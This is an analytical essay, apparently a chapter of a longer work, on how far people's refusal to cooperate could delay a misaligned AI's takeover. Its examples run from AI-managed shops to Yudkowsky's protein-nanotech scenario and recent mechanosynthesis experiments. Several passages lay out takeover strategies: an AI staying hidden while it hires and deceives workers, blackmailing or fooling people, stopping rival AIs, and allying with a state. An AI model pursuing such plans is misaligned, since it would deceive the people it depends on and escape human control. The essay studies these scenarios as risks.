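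Refusal is hardest to organise among people whose employer has adopted the AI. A grid engineer at such a company earns an ordinary salary and keeps the power on. To refuse, she would have to strike against her employer, and to some extent against her neighbours, over a suspicion about software. Her strike would achieve little unless engineers at other companies joined it.

As evidence that people would fail to coordinate, MIRI's essay cites a proposal to cut off electricity across the US for two minutes as a tribute to Thomas Edison after his death in 1931. The government considered it, but critics complained of lost production and danger to life, and President Hoover instead asked people to dim their lights for one minute if they wished. The comparison is weak, as the essay partly concedes, because survival is a much better reason for a blackout than honouring an inventor. Governments have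 also managed costly shutdowns. On 11 September 2001, US authorities cleared the country's airspace of civilian flights within hours. But a single regulator had the power to give that order, and everyone could see the attack on television. If an AI behaved well until it was ready to act, people would still be arguing about whether there was any danger.

Andon Labs has tried a very small version of such a handover. It signed a three-year lease for Luna's shop, gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to make a profit, as Stan recounts in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026). Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff, but it has not made a profit. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and forgotten it, so the company had to tell it to look up its rules and consider whether the worker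 still suited the job. Luna then recommended dismissal, and humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out in August 2026. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to advertise Andon Labs.

Andon Labs is the staff's legal employer and guarantees their pay, so Luna has only the authority the company delegates to it. The company's earlier vending machines depended on people in a similar way. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, let an agent run one of them and told it that Andon Labs staff would do physical work for an hourly fee. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes the same arrangement across seven machines, with total sales of just over $14,000.

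Better models will presumably not forget policies. The need for a legal employer could last longer, because it comes from the law, not from a weakness in the software. The Stockholm café passed a Swedish labour inspection, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, so an AI manager can already fit within strict employment rules if a company is the legal employer. That company can dismiss the AI if it is willing to. The decision would be easy while the café was using up its money, as Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported it was in May, but much harder if the AI were earning most of the company's income.

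### Winning with numbers and ordinary technology

An AI might be able to use these methods on a large scale without superhuman intelligence or new inventions. Karnofsky notes that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Using a forecast by Cotra, he supposes that the first AI able to do everything a human remote worker can do arrives around 2036. The computing power used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year, a number equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. If the copies had the skills of well-paid scientists, engineers and traders, they could earn money, rent more hardware and run still more copies.

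Having many copies would help an AI manage human workers. Lichtenberg describes a test with about 25 journalists in which an Andon Labs agent called Vendo had to buy supplies for a conference. It lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had never made, and ordered everything in a rush the night before. Hundreds of millions of copies could give each hired worker a separate supervisor, which no human employer could afford. But the copies have no hands, and each one uses servers, electricity and cooling, so a growing AI population needs more physical work done for it. How many people that would take is a separate question.

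In one thought experiment, a superintelligent AI lacks advanced technology. It can copy itself, but it can't make itself any smarter or invent anything fundamentally new, including nanotechnology, and it has to follow a plan that people could understand. It earns money, hires people and uses their work to gain more money and influence. It also prevents rival superintelligences from appearing. Eventually people loyal to it take control. It automates the infrastructure only after that, so it relies on human labour until it has power.

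The hardest step is probably stopping rival superintelligences with different goals, which could outbid the AI for workers or tell the public what it was doing. Without rivals, it could proceed slowly. Defenders of the plan expect that even if people discovered the AI, they would quarrel over what to do, because many companies and officials would by then be profiting from it.

One objection to such a plan is that no billionaire has already conquered the world by hiring people. Defenders of the plan's feasibility answer that human conspirators run out of time and attention, can't fully trust their lieutenants and fear punishment, whereas copies of one AI could share a goal and work without rest. This is a good answer to the problem of organisation, but it doesn't explain why the hired people would go along once their employer's supporters began openly taking over the government, when soldiers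 and police could still refuse.

Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story with some of the same features in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?*, which introduces a video based on the story, calls it a fictional scenario. In the story, an AI called Sable escapes its developer's control but still needs people. It stays hidden, gets money, and uses payment or deception to get people to help it. Later it causes a catastrophe that leaves the world short of workers, and people respond by giving AI and robots more of the work.

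The Sable story illustrates how an AI might avoid asking anyone to betray humanity. In it, people automate their own jobs because they urgently need the work done, and refusing would seem cruel. Because the story is fiction, it can't show that real people would behave this way.

### From errands to mines and chip plants

People's willingness to run errands for an AI is weak evidence that enough of them would run an industrial economy for it against everyone else's wishes. If 10,000 people could do an errand and the AI needs one of them, refusal works only if all 10,000 refuse. But if 1,000 people within reach know how to run a chip plant and the AI needs 900 of them, 101 refusals are enough to stop it. The AI could train replacements, but that would take time.

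Industrial work also lasts longer. The Budapest sign-holder had to cooperate for two hours, whereas a plant's staff have to come back every day and can change their minds at any time. Sceptics of takeover scenarios stress that large projects are slow even when nobody opposes them. The US Navy needed about a decade to build and fit out the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford*, and a chip plant takes years to build. They also doubt that extra intelligence would speed things up as much as people assume, because the number of scientific papers has grown enormously since the 1950s without a matching acceleration in progress.

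The usual reply is that careful planning could replace much of the trial and error here too, since engineers build a familiar thing much faster than they built the first one. How far this applies to construction, shipping and mining is uncertain, but any time saved would make refusal less likely. For example, if a project depends on a secret and has an 80 per cent chance of keeping it each year, it has about an 11 per cent chance of keeping it for ten years and a 64 per cent chance of keeping it for two.

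If the secret came out and most governments turned against the AI, it would have difficulty paying workers because banks could freeze its accounts. Cryptocurrency is harder to freeze, and 13 of the 303 listings that Mehta and Deshkumar collected are priced in it. But a miner paid in cryptocurrency still has to find shops that accept it, and the mine needs spare parts from companies that could lose their own bank accounts for supplying them. An AI that held its own territory would face sanctions or a blockade.

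A government on the AI's side would change this a great deal. Karnofsky mentions that AIs might make a deal with a state to defend their territory. Russia has kept its mines, power stations and arms factories running under heavy sanctions since 2022, and most of the people in them have kept doing their jobs. An AI that was allied with a large state, or controlled one, would have a similar workforce, and courts and police to keep it in place. It would still have trouble getting the most advanced chips, because no country makes them entirely with its own equipment and materials. Foreign suppliers could exploit this if they acted together.

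An AI that stayed hidden could use the existing industrial workforce without winning it over. Mines, grids and chip plants already have staff, who would keep working for their usual employers while the AI bought the output or advised the management. These workers could stop the AI only if they learned what it was doing before it could replace them, and if enough of them believed what they learned. An AI that revealed its aims too early, without a government's backing, would probably lose most of them quickly.

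## From ordered proteins to molecular machines

A chip plant needs hundreds of skilled people to keep working for years. Yudkowsky's best-known takeover scenario avoids that dependence by starting with machinery so small that a few strangers could make the first pieces in a few days, without knowing what they were for.

Yudkowsky (2008) described the scenario in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, and he repeated it more briefly in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons why he expects superintelligence to end in disaster. An AI designs new proteins, the chain-like molecules that fold into most of the working parts of a living cell. It emails the designs to companies that make such molecules to order, and gets someone to combine what arrives. The result is a crude molecular machine that follows the AI's instructions. The AI uses it to build a better machine, then uses that one to build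 another, until it has tiny factories that can copy themselves and make almost anything, including power supplies and computers.

As an argument, the scenario has four premises:

1. Tiny machines that copy themselves and build other things are physically possible.
2. A superintelligence could design the first of them with few experiments or none.
3. It could get people to make them without revealing their purpose.
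4. These machines could build better ones until the AI no longer needed people.

If all four are true, the dependence period might last only weeks. People could interrupt the plan by refusing to make the proteins, or later by cutting off the AI's electricity. How many chances they get depends mostly on how many experiments the AI needs.

### The people in the scenario

| Stage | People the AI needs | What they would probably know |
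|---|---|---|
| Designing the proteins | Staff of its data centre | The AI is using a lot of computing power |
| Making them | Technicians and couriers | A customer has paid for an unfamiliar molecule |
| Combining them | One person | Some instructions and a cover story |
| Building better machines | Whoever looks after the equipment | Something unusual is going on |
| Replacing human industry | Power station and data centre staff, until the machines can take over | Possibly everything |

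Refusal would be least effective at the companies that make the proteins. A technician who fills orders there has no reason to reject one more, and if she did, the AI could send it to a competitor. The person who combines the proteins is just as replaceable. Yudkowsky suggested that the AI could pay, blackmail or fool someone into doing it. If the task looks as harmless as the errands on RentAHuman, stopping the AI would require nearly everyone who could do it to refuse.

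People might have a better chance of stopping the AI once the first machine exists. *One does not simply replace the humans*, an online reply to Yudkowsky, points out that each tiny machine could hold very little computing power. The AI would have to control the machines from outside, so the person who combined the proteins would presumably also have to connect the apparatus to the internet. The AI would still rely on the people who run its servers and the electricity grid, and would have to replace them all before anyone found the factory and destroyed it. A commenter answered that the machines might spread too widely for anyone to stop them.

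Which of them is right depends on how fast the machines multiply. If their number doubles every hour, it grows nearly 17 million-fold in a day, and the grid's engineers might not hear of it in time to react. At one doubling a month, it grows about 4,000-fold in a year, so people could have months to notice.

The AI might not need to hide the machines. Another commenter imagined an AI sending people complicated blueprints for self-copying machines, supposedly for making Mars habitable. It could cooperate for as long as that was useful, checking at every step whether it could manage without people. Everyone involved would know they were building powerful technology for an AI and could refuse for that reason alone, but they would not want to if they trusted it.

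### What living cells prove

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such machines are possible because nature is full of them. Algae are solar-powered factories, roughly a thousandth of a millimetre wide, that can double their numbers in less than a day. They contain ribosomes, molecular machines that assemble whatever protein their instructions specify. Fruit flies and porcupines have essentially the same ribosomes, so one kind of factory can build very different things. Proteins can also make other materials, such as bone and wood, so a designer who starts with ribosomes isn't limited to soft materials.

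The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a good designer could greatly improve on these natural machines, because evolution is a poor one. Evolution proceeds by small changes that must each be useful straight away. The giraffe, for example, has a nerve that runs from its brain down the length of its neck, loops round an artery near the heart and climbs back up to the throat. The route was direct in fish, and it lengthened as necks did. Correcting it would take several changes at once, none of them useful without the others. Suppose an improvement needs five particular genes, and 10 per cent of animals carry each one. Only one animal in 100,000 will have all five, which is too few for evolution to favour the combination, but an engineer could make all five changes together.

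Proteins are also weak. The forces that hold a folded protein in shape are at best a tenth as strong as the bonds between the carbon atoms in diamond. Yudkowsky and Soares think this weakness helped evolution, because a small change to a loosely held structure often produces something that still works, and occasionally works better. A designer who planned ahead could use stronger materials. In 1998 the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas designed an artificial red blood cell of diamond-like material, though nobody knows how to build it. By his calculations, it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as a natural one of the same volume.

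*re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, a reply from a critic, disputes what the absence of diamond in animals proves. Growing diamond takes highly reactive chemicals, which can only be produced under extreme conditions that nothing microscopic could contain, whereas the mineral in bone forms from ingredients that dissolve in water and that proteins can carry. If this is correct, animals lack diamond bones because of chemistry, and an AI working with cell-sized machines would face the same constraint. But the criticism doesn't affect the examples of the giraffe's nerve and the algae. An AI that could redesign something like algae might not need diamond.

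Biology is therefore good evidence for the first premise, that such machines are possible, but much weaker evidence that an AI could build new ones soon. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves note that even if physics allows a technology, the first AIs smarter than people might not be able to build it. Epoch AI makes a similar point about fruit flies, whose numbers can double in days. The flies prove that physical things can multiply that fast, but they are weak evidence that an AI's machines would.

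A correct calculation can show that something is possible without showing how long it will take to achieve. Epoch mentions Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who showed in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. The first rocket reached space 41 years later. Yudkowsky and Soares mention the physicist Richard Feynman, who calculated in 1959 that every book ever written could fit into a speck of material an eighth of a millimetre wide. More than sixty years later, the storage element of a two-terabyte memory card is almost five times as wide as Feynman's speck and holds a fifty-seventh of the information.

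An AI might greatly shorten such waits, but almost nobody has tried to estimate by how much. Epoch would like researchers to pick a technology, assume a certain number of AI workers with certain abilities and equipment, and work out how long the job would take. The only public example it could think of is about solar power.

### Why thinking may not be enough

Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, answered a version of the protein scenario in The Technium's *Thinkism*. "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He thinks not much would happen on the day after a smarter-than-human AI appeared. He argues that even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would discover nothing new about particles without a collider, because they would have no new data. Intelligence can't speed up living cells either. Simulations can run faster than life, but someone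 has to check them against real cells, which takes as long as the cells do.

Kelly's main examples are cancer and ageing, where the wait is hard to avoid. To find out whether a treatment makes people live longer, researchers have to wait and see how long they live. Molecular machines work much faster. Kinesin, a protein that carries cargo inside cells, takes up to 200 steps a second. A test of a similar machine might take only moments, although preparing it could still take days. Kelly's argument is therefore stronger against instant cures than against instant nanotechnology. In The Technium's *The Thinkism Fallacy*, he adds that solving problems takes imagination and perseverance, which people could supply, but it is hard to see why a superintelligence would lack either.

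Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), gives a more careful account of what holds intelligence back. Amodei, who trained as a biologist and runs the AI company Anthropic, borrows an idea from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and a research project may gain little from more intelligence if it is short of something else. He lists five things it might be short of or up against:

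- the speed of the outside world, since cells grow and materials react at their own rate, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones
- data, where nobody has made the necessary measurements
- predictability, since some systems are too chaotic for any mind to forecast far ahead
- human permission and cooperation, including laws and people's habits
- the laws of physics.

A misaligned AI would escape some of the human constraints, the fourth item on Amodei's list, because it could ignore the rules on clinical trials. But it would still need people to carry out experiments, so the constraints that remained would largely consist of human refusal.

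Amodei disagrees with Kelly's conclusion. He expects intelligence to find ways round many of these limits in time, for instance by inventing a test-tube method that replaces experiments on animals. He thinks about one major discovery a year may account for over half of all progress in biology, and that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. An AI that saw such connections sooner could start without new data. A participant in *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of the essay, thought even this was too cautious, and asked how anyone could be confident that there is no way round most of the limits.

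The most direct attack on the protein scenario is a forum post, *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*. It accepts that self-copying molecular machines may be possible, but disputes that an AI could get them right the first time. Engineers often manage this with electronics because they build new products from components they understand extremely well. No one has a catalogue of such components for new molecular machines, and compiling one would take experiments on those molecules.

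Simulation can't yet fully replace these experiments. Physicists know the laws that govern atoms, but an exact simulation of a large molecular system takes far more computing power than anyone has. They use approximations instead, and measure real samples to find where these fail. The post also argues that the AI probably couldn't hide its research inside unrelated projects, because experiments on something else wouldn't yield the data it needs. Starting from living cells would save some work, but the AI would still have to make the cells communicate with it and act together, which nobody can do yet.

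If all this is right, the AI would need excellent laboratories whose staff built prototypes and reported in detail how each one failed. With a little cooperation from the rest of the world, people who wanted to delay the AI could do so for years. The post's author expects this to remain true for several years at least, but thinks that flexible factories, humanoid robots or further research on nanotechnology could change it over several decades.

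Defenders of the scenario replied underneath. One pointed out that a designer needs computationally intensive simulations only for the basic parts. Engineers simulate a transistor in detail, for example, but treat it as a simple component when they design a circuit. Another quoted Eric Drexler, the engineer whose book *Nanosystems* (1992) founded much of this field. Drexler observes that nobody calculates the strength of a particular steel from the laws of physics. Engineers look it up or pull a sample until it breaks, then design a bridge with a margin of safety. But his example also supports the critics, because the margin depends on somebody having tested the steel.

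In his own reply, Yudkowsky recalled that in 2008 people told him even a superintelligence could not predict how a protein folds, which he too had considered the hardest step. AlphaFold 2, an AI system far short of superintelligence, later predicted folding for proteins in general. He argued that the reasoning in the post would have led people to call AlphaFold impossible.

That is a fair point about the record of confident scepticism, but AlphaFold learned from a large database of natural proteins whose shapes scientists had already measured. It therefore shows what an AI can do after people have run the experiments. An AI designing a new kind of molecular machine would have no comparable database. Yudkowsky answers that it could choose proteins that fold in unusually predictable ways, which is easier than predicting the shapes of proteins that evolved naturally.

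A commenter also objected that AlphaFold still made errors, and that errors build up in a complicated design. If a machine has 20 parts and the AI is 95 per cent sure of each, the chance that all of them work is about 36 per cent. The AI could raise that chance by including spare designs, as long as the spares did not fail for the same reason.

### How much faster a project could go

Suppose a project takes human researchers 10 years of thinking and 5 years of experiments, and they never do both at once. If an AI thinks *s* times as fast as they do and cuts the time for experiments by a factor of *k*, the project takes

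10/*s* + 5/*k* years.

An AI that thinks 10,000 times as fast finishes the thinking in about nine hours. If the experiments take as long as before (*k* = 1), it finishes the whole project in five years and nine hours, only three times as fast as the human team. Thinking even faster could save at most those nine hours. The AI has to cut the time spent on experiments tenfold to finish in six months and sixtyfold to finish in one month.

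A cut of that size is more plausible than it sounds. If the five years consist of 60 month-long rounds of tests, each depending on the last, running more tests side by side won't help. But if the AI understands the early results well enough to skip 50 rounds, it needs only ten months, or ten weeks if it also finds a test that takes a week instead of a month. With fewer rounds, people also have fewer chances to grow suspicious and stop the work.

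The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives several reasons to expect a large cut in the time spent on experiments. An AI might combine tests, have laboratories make faster tools, or replace a slow, reliable test with many quick, unreliable ones that together give the same confidence. It might also find the answer in old measurements, or build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true.

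Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the use of old measurements with Einstein's general theory of relativity. The best-known test on new data came in 1919, more than three years after Einstein published the theory, when astronomers photographed stars near the sun during an eclipse. Careful thinkers did not need to wait for that test, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong. This is a good example of what a brilliant mind can get from existing data, but astronomers had tracked Mercury accurately for a long time before Einstein used their measurements. The two sides disagree about whether chemistry journals already contain equivalent data for molecular machines, and the critics think they do not.

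Another of their examples is the Human Genome Project, which scientists expected to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. They finished two years early and $300 million under budget, mapping most of the genome in the last two years with better methods and equipment. This supports the claim that clever people work to remove whatever is slowing them down. But the project still took 13 years, because they spent most of that time getting ready to work that fast. A superintelligence would presumably be ready sooner, though it might still have to build the better equipment first.

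Building a device that works in every case is practical when there are few cases. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that engineers gave the GPS satellites one clock that followed Einstein's theory and another that didn't, which covered both possibilities. A machine that depended on ten unknown facts, each with two possibilities, would have to work under 1,024 combinations. That might be feasible if most of the facts barely affected the design, and a good designer would look for machines of that kind.

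These methods would probably greatly reduce the number of experiments needed, but it is much less clear that they would reduce it to the single attempt in Yudkowsky's scenario, or even to a few. There may also be a delay that clever design can't remove. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, an analysis of how quickly AI and robots could expand industry, suggests that some technologies may not speed up until that expansion has begun, because researchers lack the physical infrastructure for their experiments. If molecular machines are one of these technologies, an AI would need ordinary factories before it could build them.

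### GPT-5 in a robotic laboratory

AI systems have begun to direct experiments. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5, a model released in August 2025, to a laboratory in Boston where robots do most of the handling. They asked it to find a cheaper way to make a standard test protein outside living cells. As OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes, GPT-5 proposed a batch of mixtures, software rejected any that the robots couldn't make, and the robots made and measured the rest. GPT-5 then studied the results and proposed the next batch.

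After six rounds the protein cost $422 a gram, 40 per cent less than the previous best of $698. In the project's research paper, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues count 29,527 different mixtures in six months. OpenAI's announcement gives the number as more than 36,000.

People still prepared the chemicals and loaded and unloaded the machines. When GPT-5's notes reported that identical mixtures were giving different results, Ginkgo's staff tested the ingredients by hand and changed some of them. They also bought extra ingredients that GPT-5 requested. Halfway through, they improved the genetic template and the way they prepared the cell material. Results jumped in the next round, but by then the researchers had also given GPT-5 internet access and a paper describing the previous record, so it is hard to tell how much of the jump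 was due to the model. The record price came from tests that people ran by hand in small tubes.

Each round of the project's reactions was meant to run for 20 hours, so six rounds in a row would need only about five days, yet the work took six months. Much of the rest presumably went on preparing materials, improving the process and waiting for busy robots. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares, because it suggests that the chemistry needs far less time than experiments currently take. But GPT-5 could not have removed those delays with more reasoning. Someone had to prepare the materials, and a faster project would have needed more staff or more robots.

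The task was also much easier than inventing a molecular machine. Researchers had made this protein many times before, and every mixture received a score, so GPT-5 always had a measure of its progress. If a new machine fails outright, its designer may have little idea why. OpenAI adds that the result covers one protein and one production method, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* called the limitations significant. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and later models can presumably design better experiments, but they still need somebody to load the lab equipment.

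The change in the kind of work may matter more for human refusal than the 40 per cent. A scientist who plans an experiment has to understand it and may object to its purpose, but a technician who loads trays of chemicals for thousands of mixtures chosen by an AI needs to understand very little. She could still stop the laboratory by walking out, but would have less reason to. Her job may also disappear. In a 2018 talk that a commenter quotes under *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process*, the biologist Dan Gibson described a prototype that received genetic code by email and turned it into drugs or vaccines in a day or two, without human intervention. Such machines would remove the technicians from the second stage of Yudkowsky's scenario, though people would still have to supply and repair the machines.

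### Does the argument need this example?

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky makes the general claim that a sufficiently intelligent system would easily gain overwhelming abilities "independent of human infrastructure", and gives nanotechnology as his usual example. He has never said that a superintelligence must use proteins, and he regards the example as a lower bound, since a real superintelligence would probably think of something better. His supporters conclude that refuting the example does not weaken the general claim. Critics answer that he has used the same example for many years, presumably because it seemed one of the clearest, and that when the example fails, people should become at least a little less confident in the claim.

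Simple probability supports the critics, but how much confidence people should lose depends on how many other routes the AI has. Suppose it has ten possible ways to become independent quickly, each with a 30 per cent chance of working regardless of the others. The chance that at least one works is about 97 per cent, and ruling out the protein route lowers it only to 96. If there are only two routes, ruling one out lowers the chance from 51 per cent to 30.

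This calculation assumes that the routes fail for separate reasons, but the main objection to the protein scenario would apply to the AI's other inventions too. If new technology of any kind takes years of experiments, even inventions nobody has thought of yet would be slow to develop. Someone who gives that a 50 per cent chance can't be more than 50 per cent confident that the AI will quickly invent its way to independence, however many inventions are available to it. A purely chemical objection, such as the one about diamond, matters far less because the AI could use another material.

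Supporters also say that people can't expect to predict a superintelligence's plans, any more than a beginner at chess can predict a grandmaster's moves. Epoch AI has a useful reply, which is to ask whether a billion AIs, each about as good as the best human experts, could build molecular machines within a few years. If so, a billion smarter ones surely could too. If not, researchers would at least learn which extra abilities the claim depends on.

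Yudkowsky and Soares's book doesn't rely on nanotechnology, but how long refusal could hold an AI back depends heavily on it. Without molecular factories, the AI would need robots that could run its power stations, or people willing to keep running them. Even *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process* accepts that an AI could take control of human institutions by turning people against each other. That AI might well win, but it would still need some of those people afterwards.

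## Attempts to build with single atoms

The tiny factories at the end of Yudkowsky's protein scenario would use atomically precise manufacturing, building objects by placing atoms or small molecules at chosen positions. People who expect a short dependence period often rely on this idea, because such a factory could replace mines, chip plants and power stations all at once. Scientists argued for decades about whether it would work without experiments to draw on, but they have had some since 2025.

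### Drexler's factory and Smalley's fingers

Drexler described the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out the engineering in *Nanosystems*. Ordinary chemistry mixes molecules and lets them collide at random. In Drexler's factory, a tiny rigid arm would carry a reactive molecule to an exact spot on the product and press it there until a bond formed, a process called mechanosynthesis. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* likens the whole machine to a super-fast 3D printer.

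The idea matters so much to forecasts of AI takeover because, if Drexler's figures are right, an AI that owned one of his factories might need people for only a few more days. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that looked into the field in the mid-2010s, lists his figures. Each device would perform over a million operations a second. A factory would make a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours, and could double its own equipment in the same time. Given enough material and power, a one-kilogram factory that doubled every 10,000 seconds would weigh about 400 kilograms after a day and 160 tonnes after two.

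Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, thought chemistry would not allow machines to build with single atoms. He and Drexler argued about this in print in 2003. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an article for supporters of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), summarizes the exchange. Smalley's "fat fingers" objection was that a machine would have to control many atoms at once to steer a reaction, and its fingers, also made of atoms, would not all fit. His "sticky fingers" objection was that a finger able to hold a reactive fragment might be unable to let go.

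Drexler replied that his machine had no such fingers. A tool would hold one reactive group by an ordinary chemical bond, and the tool's shape and path would leave that group few ways to react. Whether the tool releases the group depends on which bond breaks first when the tool pulls away, and a designer can influence that by choosing the atoms on either side of the bond. Drexler has also called "atom by atom" a technically inaccurate way of popularising his proposal.

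Nobody Open Philanthropy interviewed thought the debate had settled the matter. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences pointed to no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but judged that no one could reliably predict the speed, error rate or range of such machines, and recommended funding experiments. The Royal Society, Britain's science academy, was more dismissive and had seen no evidence that such machines were possible. Drexler and Chris Phoenix, another advocate, thought a decade might be enough to develop them, given heavy investment and agreement on the method. The other three specialists expected it to take longer.

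One of those three was Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who moves single molecules in his research. IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* quotes his complaint in a 2005 debate that nobody had done a single mechanosynthesis experiment. Even the most basic step, pulling one hydrogen atom off a diamond surface, was still only a proposal.

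### The Nanofactory Collaboration

Robert Freitas, who designed the artificial blood cell, and Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration in the early 2000s to turn the proposal into a machine. They planned to make mechanosynthesis work on diamond, use it to build complex structures under computer control, find a way to run huge numbers of tools side by side, and then build a factory that could copy itself. They expected to finish the first three steps by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

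*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a 2023 review by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, describes how the project went. Nearly everyone on it worked on theory. In one representative paper, they simulated a tool that places a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The review compares this to laying bricks when the only way to hold a brick is to glue it to your hand. You glue the brick to the wall as well, then rip your hand away and hope that the brick comes off your hand and not off the wall.

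In the simulation, the carbon pair bonded to the diamond easily, but pulling the tool away took more energy. A machine could supply enough to leave the carbon behind, but tearing the carbon back off the surface took less. A tool that held the carbon with germanium atoms failed four times out of five, and one that used silicon atoms failed every time. This was Smalley's sticky finger problem, and it appeared in a calculation by people who thought he was wrong. In a later simulation the germanium tool succeeded every time, which titotal found hard to believe. The tools could also damage each other. Two that met tip to tip would fuse, and one that brushed against another could tear hydrogen off it, which is a problem for a factory that needs vast numbers of them close together.

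Moriarty joined as the only experimenter, and his project began in 2008. He told titotal that his group spent ten months on diamond and got no more than a few blurred images. The microscope's tip caused much of the trouble. On silicon, a researcher can repair a damaged tip by pushing it into the surface, which coats the end with fresh silicon. Diamond is too hard for that, so the researcher has to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there, and move it back. Good diamond surfaces are also difficult to prepare, whereas silicon only needs heating to about 1,200°C. Moriarty's group switched to silicon and did much better, making a tiny mechanical switch, but it never placed carbon on diamond. The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s.

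titotal concluded that the technology was "20 years away" from being 20 years away, and guessed that at the rate of research in 2023 it would take at least 60 years, if it came at all. The guess leaves out a superintelligence, because titotal assumed that AI would not start improving itself explosively. It drew heavily on the failure of the first step. If placing one pair of carbon atoms was too hard, a self-copying factory had to be very far off.

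### Carbon on silicon

Some of the same people were still working at a private company. The chemist Damian Allis joined Nanofactory Corporation in 2008, according to *Frontiers of Longevity Science* on his website, Somewhereville. The Canadian Bank Note Company, which prints banknotes and passports, bought the firm in 2017, and it became CBN Nano Technologies, in Ottawa. Freitas and Merkle co-wrote its main papers, and the Canadian government pays for part of the work. The firm posted an early paper on its molecular tools in August 2025, which Allis announced on Somewhereville in *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025).

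The company's method starts from the problem that had troubled Moriarty. A scanning tunnelling microscope brings a sharp tip very close to a surface and measures the tiny current that crosses the gap. The current depends on the distance, so it reveals the position of single atoms. But researchers rarely know exactly which atoms sit at the end of the tip, and the tip changes whenever it touches something. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, reversed this arrangement. Their moving probe is a silicon chip whose flat, clean top serves as the building site. Thousands of identical tall molecules stand on the opposite surface, and each can act as a sharp tip and as a chemical tool.

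As a first test, the researchers used the molecules to pull hydrogen atoms off the silicon. They removed a single atom in 27 of 28 attempts, and a second one nearby in all 24 attempts. But in 10 of those 51 successes, the wrong atom came off.

Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used the same microscope to add carbon. Their tool is a small cage of carbon atoms with one germanium atom in it. Three legs fix the cage to the surface, and two carbon atoms stick up from the germanium under a protective iodine atom. They work in a vacuum at 4 degrees above absolute zero, as follows:

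1. They use the molecule to take an image of the building site, where hydrogen covers the silicon.
2. With pulses of voltage they knock off two hydrogen atoms, which leaves two reactive spots.
3. They move the molecule away from the site and raise the voltage until its iodine cap comes off.
4. They line up the bare carbon pair with the two spots and switch the voltage off.
5. They push the surfaces together and pull them apart, a little closer each time, and take a new image after every try until something changes.
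6. They move to an unused molecule and inspect the result with it.

In the fifth step, the end of the carbon pair bonds to the silicon. As the surfaces separate, the bond between the carbon and the germanium breaks. The pair stands on end for a moment, then topples and bonds to the silicon on the other side.

The team repeated this to build two short carbon chains next to each other, and counted how often each stage worked:

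| Stage | Successes | Attempts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place one carbon pair | 184 | 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 | 73 | 97% |
| Add a pair on top of one, making a chain of four | 45 | 49 | 92% |
| Do the same to the other | 27 | 32 | 84% |

At these rates, all four stages would succeed in about 70 per cent of runs. The longest chain had four carbon atoms. The largest pattern was an X of nine pairs, or 18 atoms. Single pairs stayed in place for days to weeks.

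A companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), shows how much the result depends on the surface and the tool's design. The researchers used the same tool on bare silicon, without the hydrogen and the prepared spots. It left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and it often pulled out a silicon atom instead. They then replaced the tool's germanium atom with carbon and shortened its legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom every time, in 63 attempts at 4 degrees above absolute zero and 100 attempts at 77 degrees, a temperature that cheap liquid nitrogen can reach. A hundred successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of 3 or 4 per cent. When one operation left a stray silicon atom on the surface, the researchers found and removed it, which is a first, manual form of error correction.

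All this evidence comes from one company that hopes to sell the technology, and Blue and colleagues keep their underlying data private as the company's intellectual property. The microscope images also don't directly show which atoms are carbon, so the researchers identify the carbon by comparing their images with simulated ones, and by how the tool's own images change after it loses its load. In *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene*, MacLean, Savoie and colleagues (2026) support the identification by making the same structure a different way, stripping the hydrogen from two simple gases. But they also work at CBN, and Biostasis lists replication by another laboratory among the remaining tasks.

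### Which doubts the experiments answer

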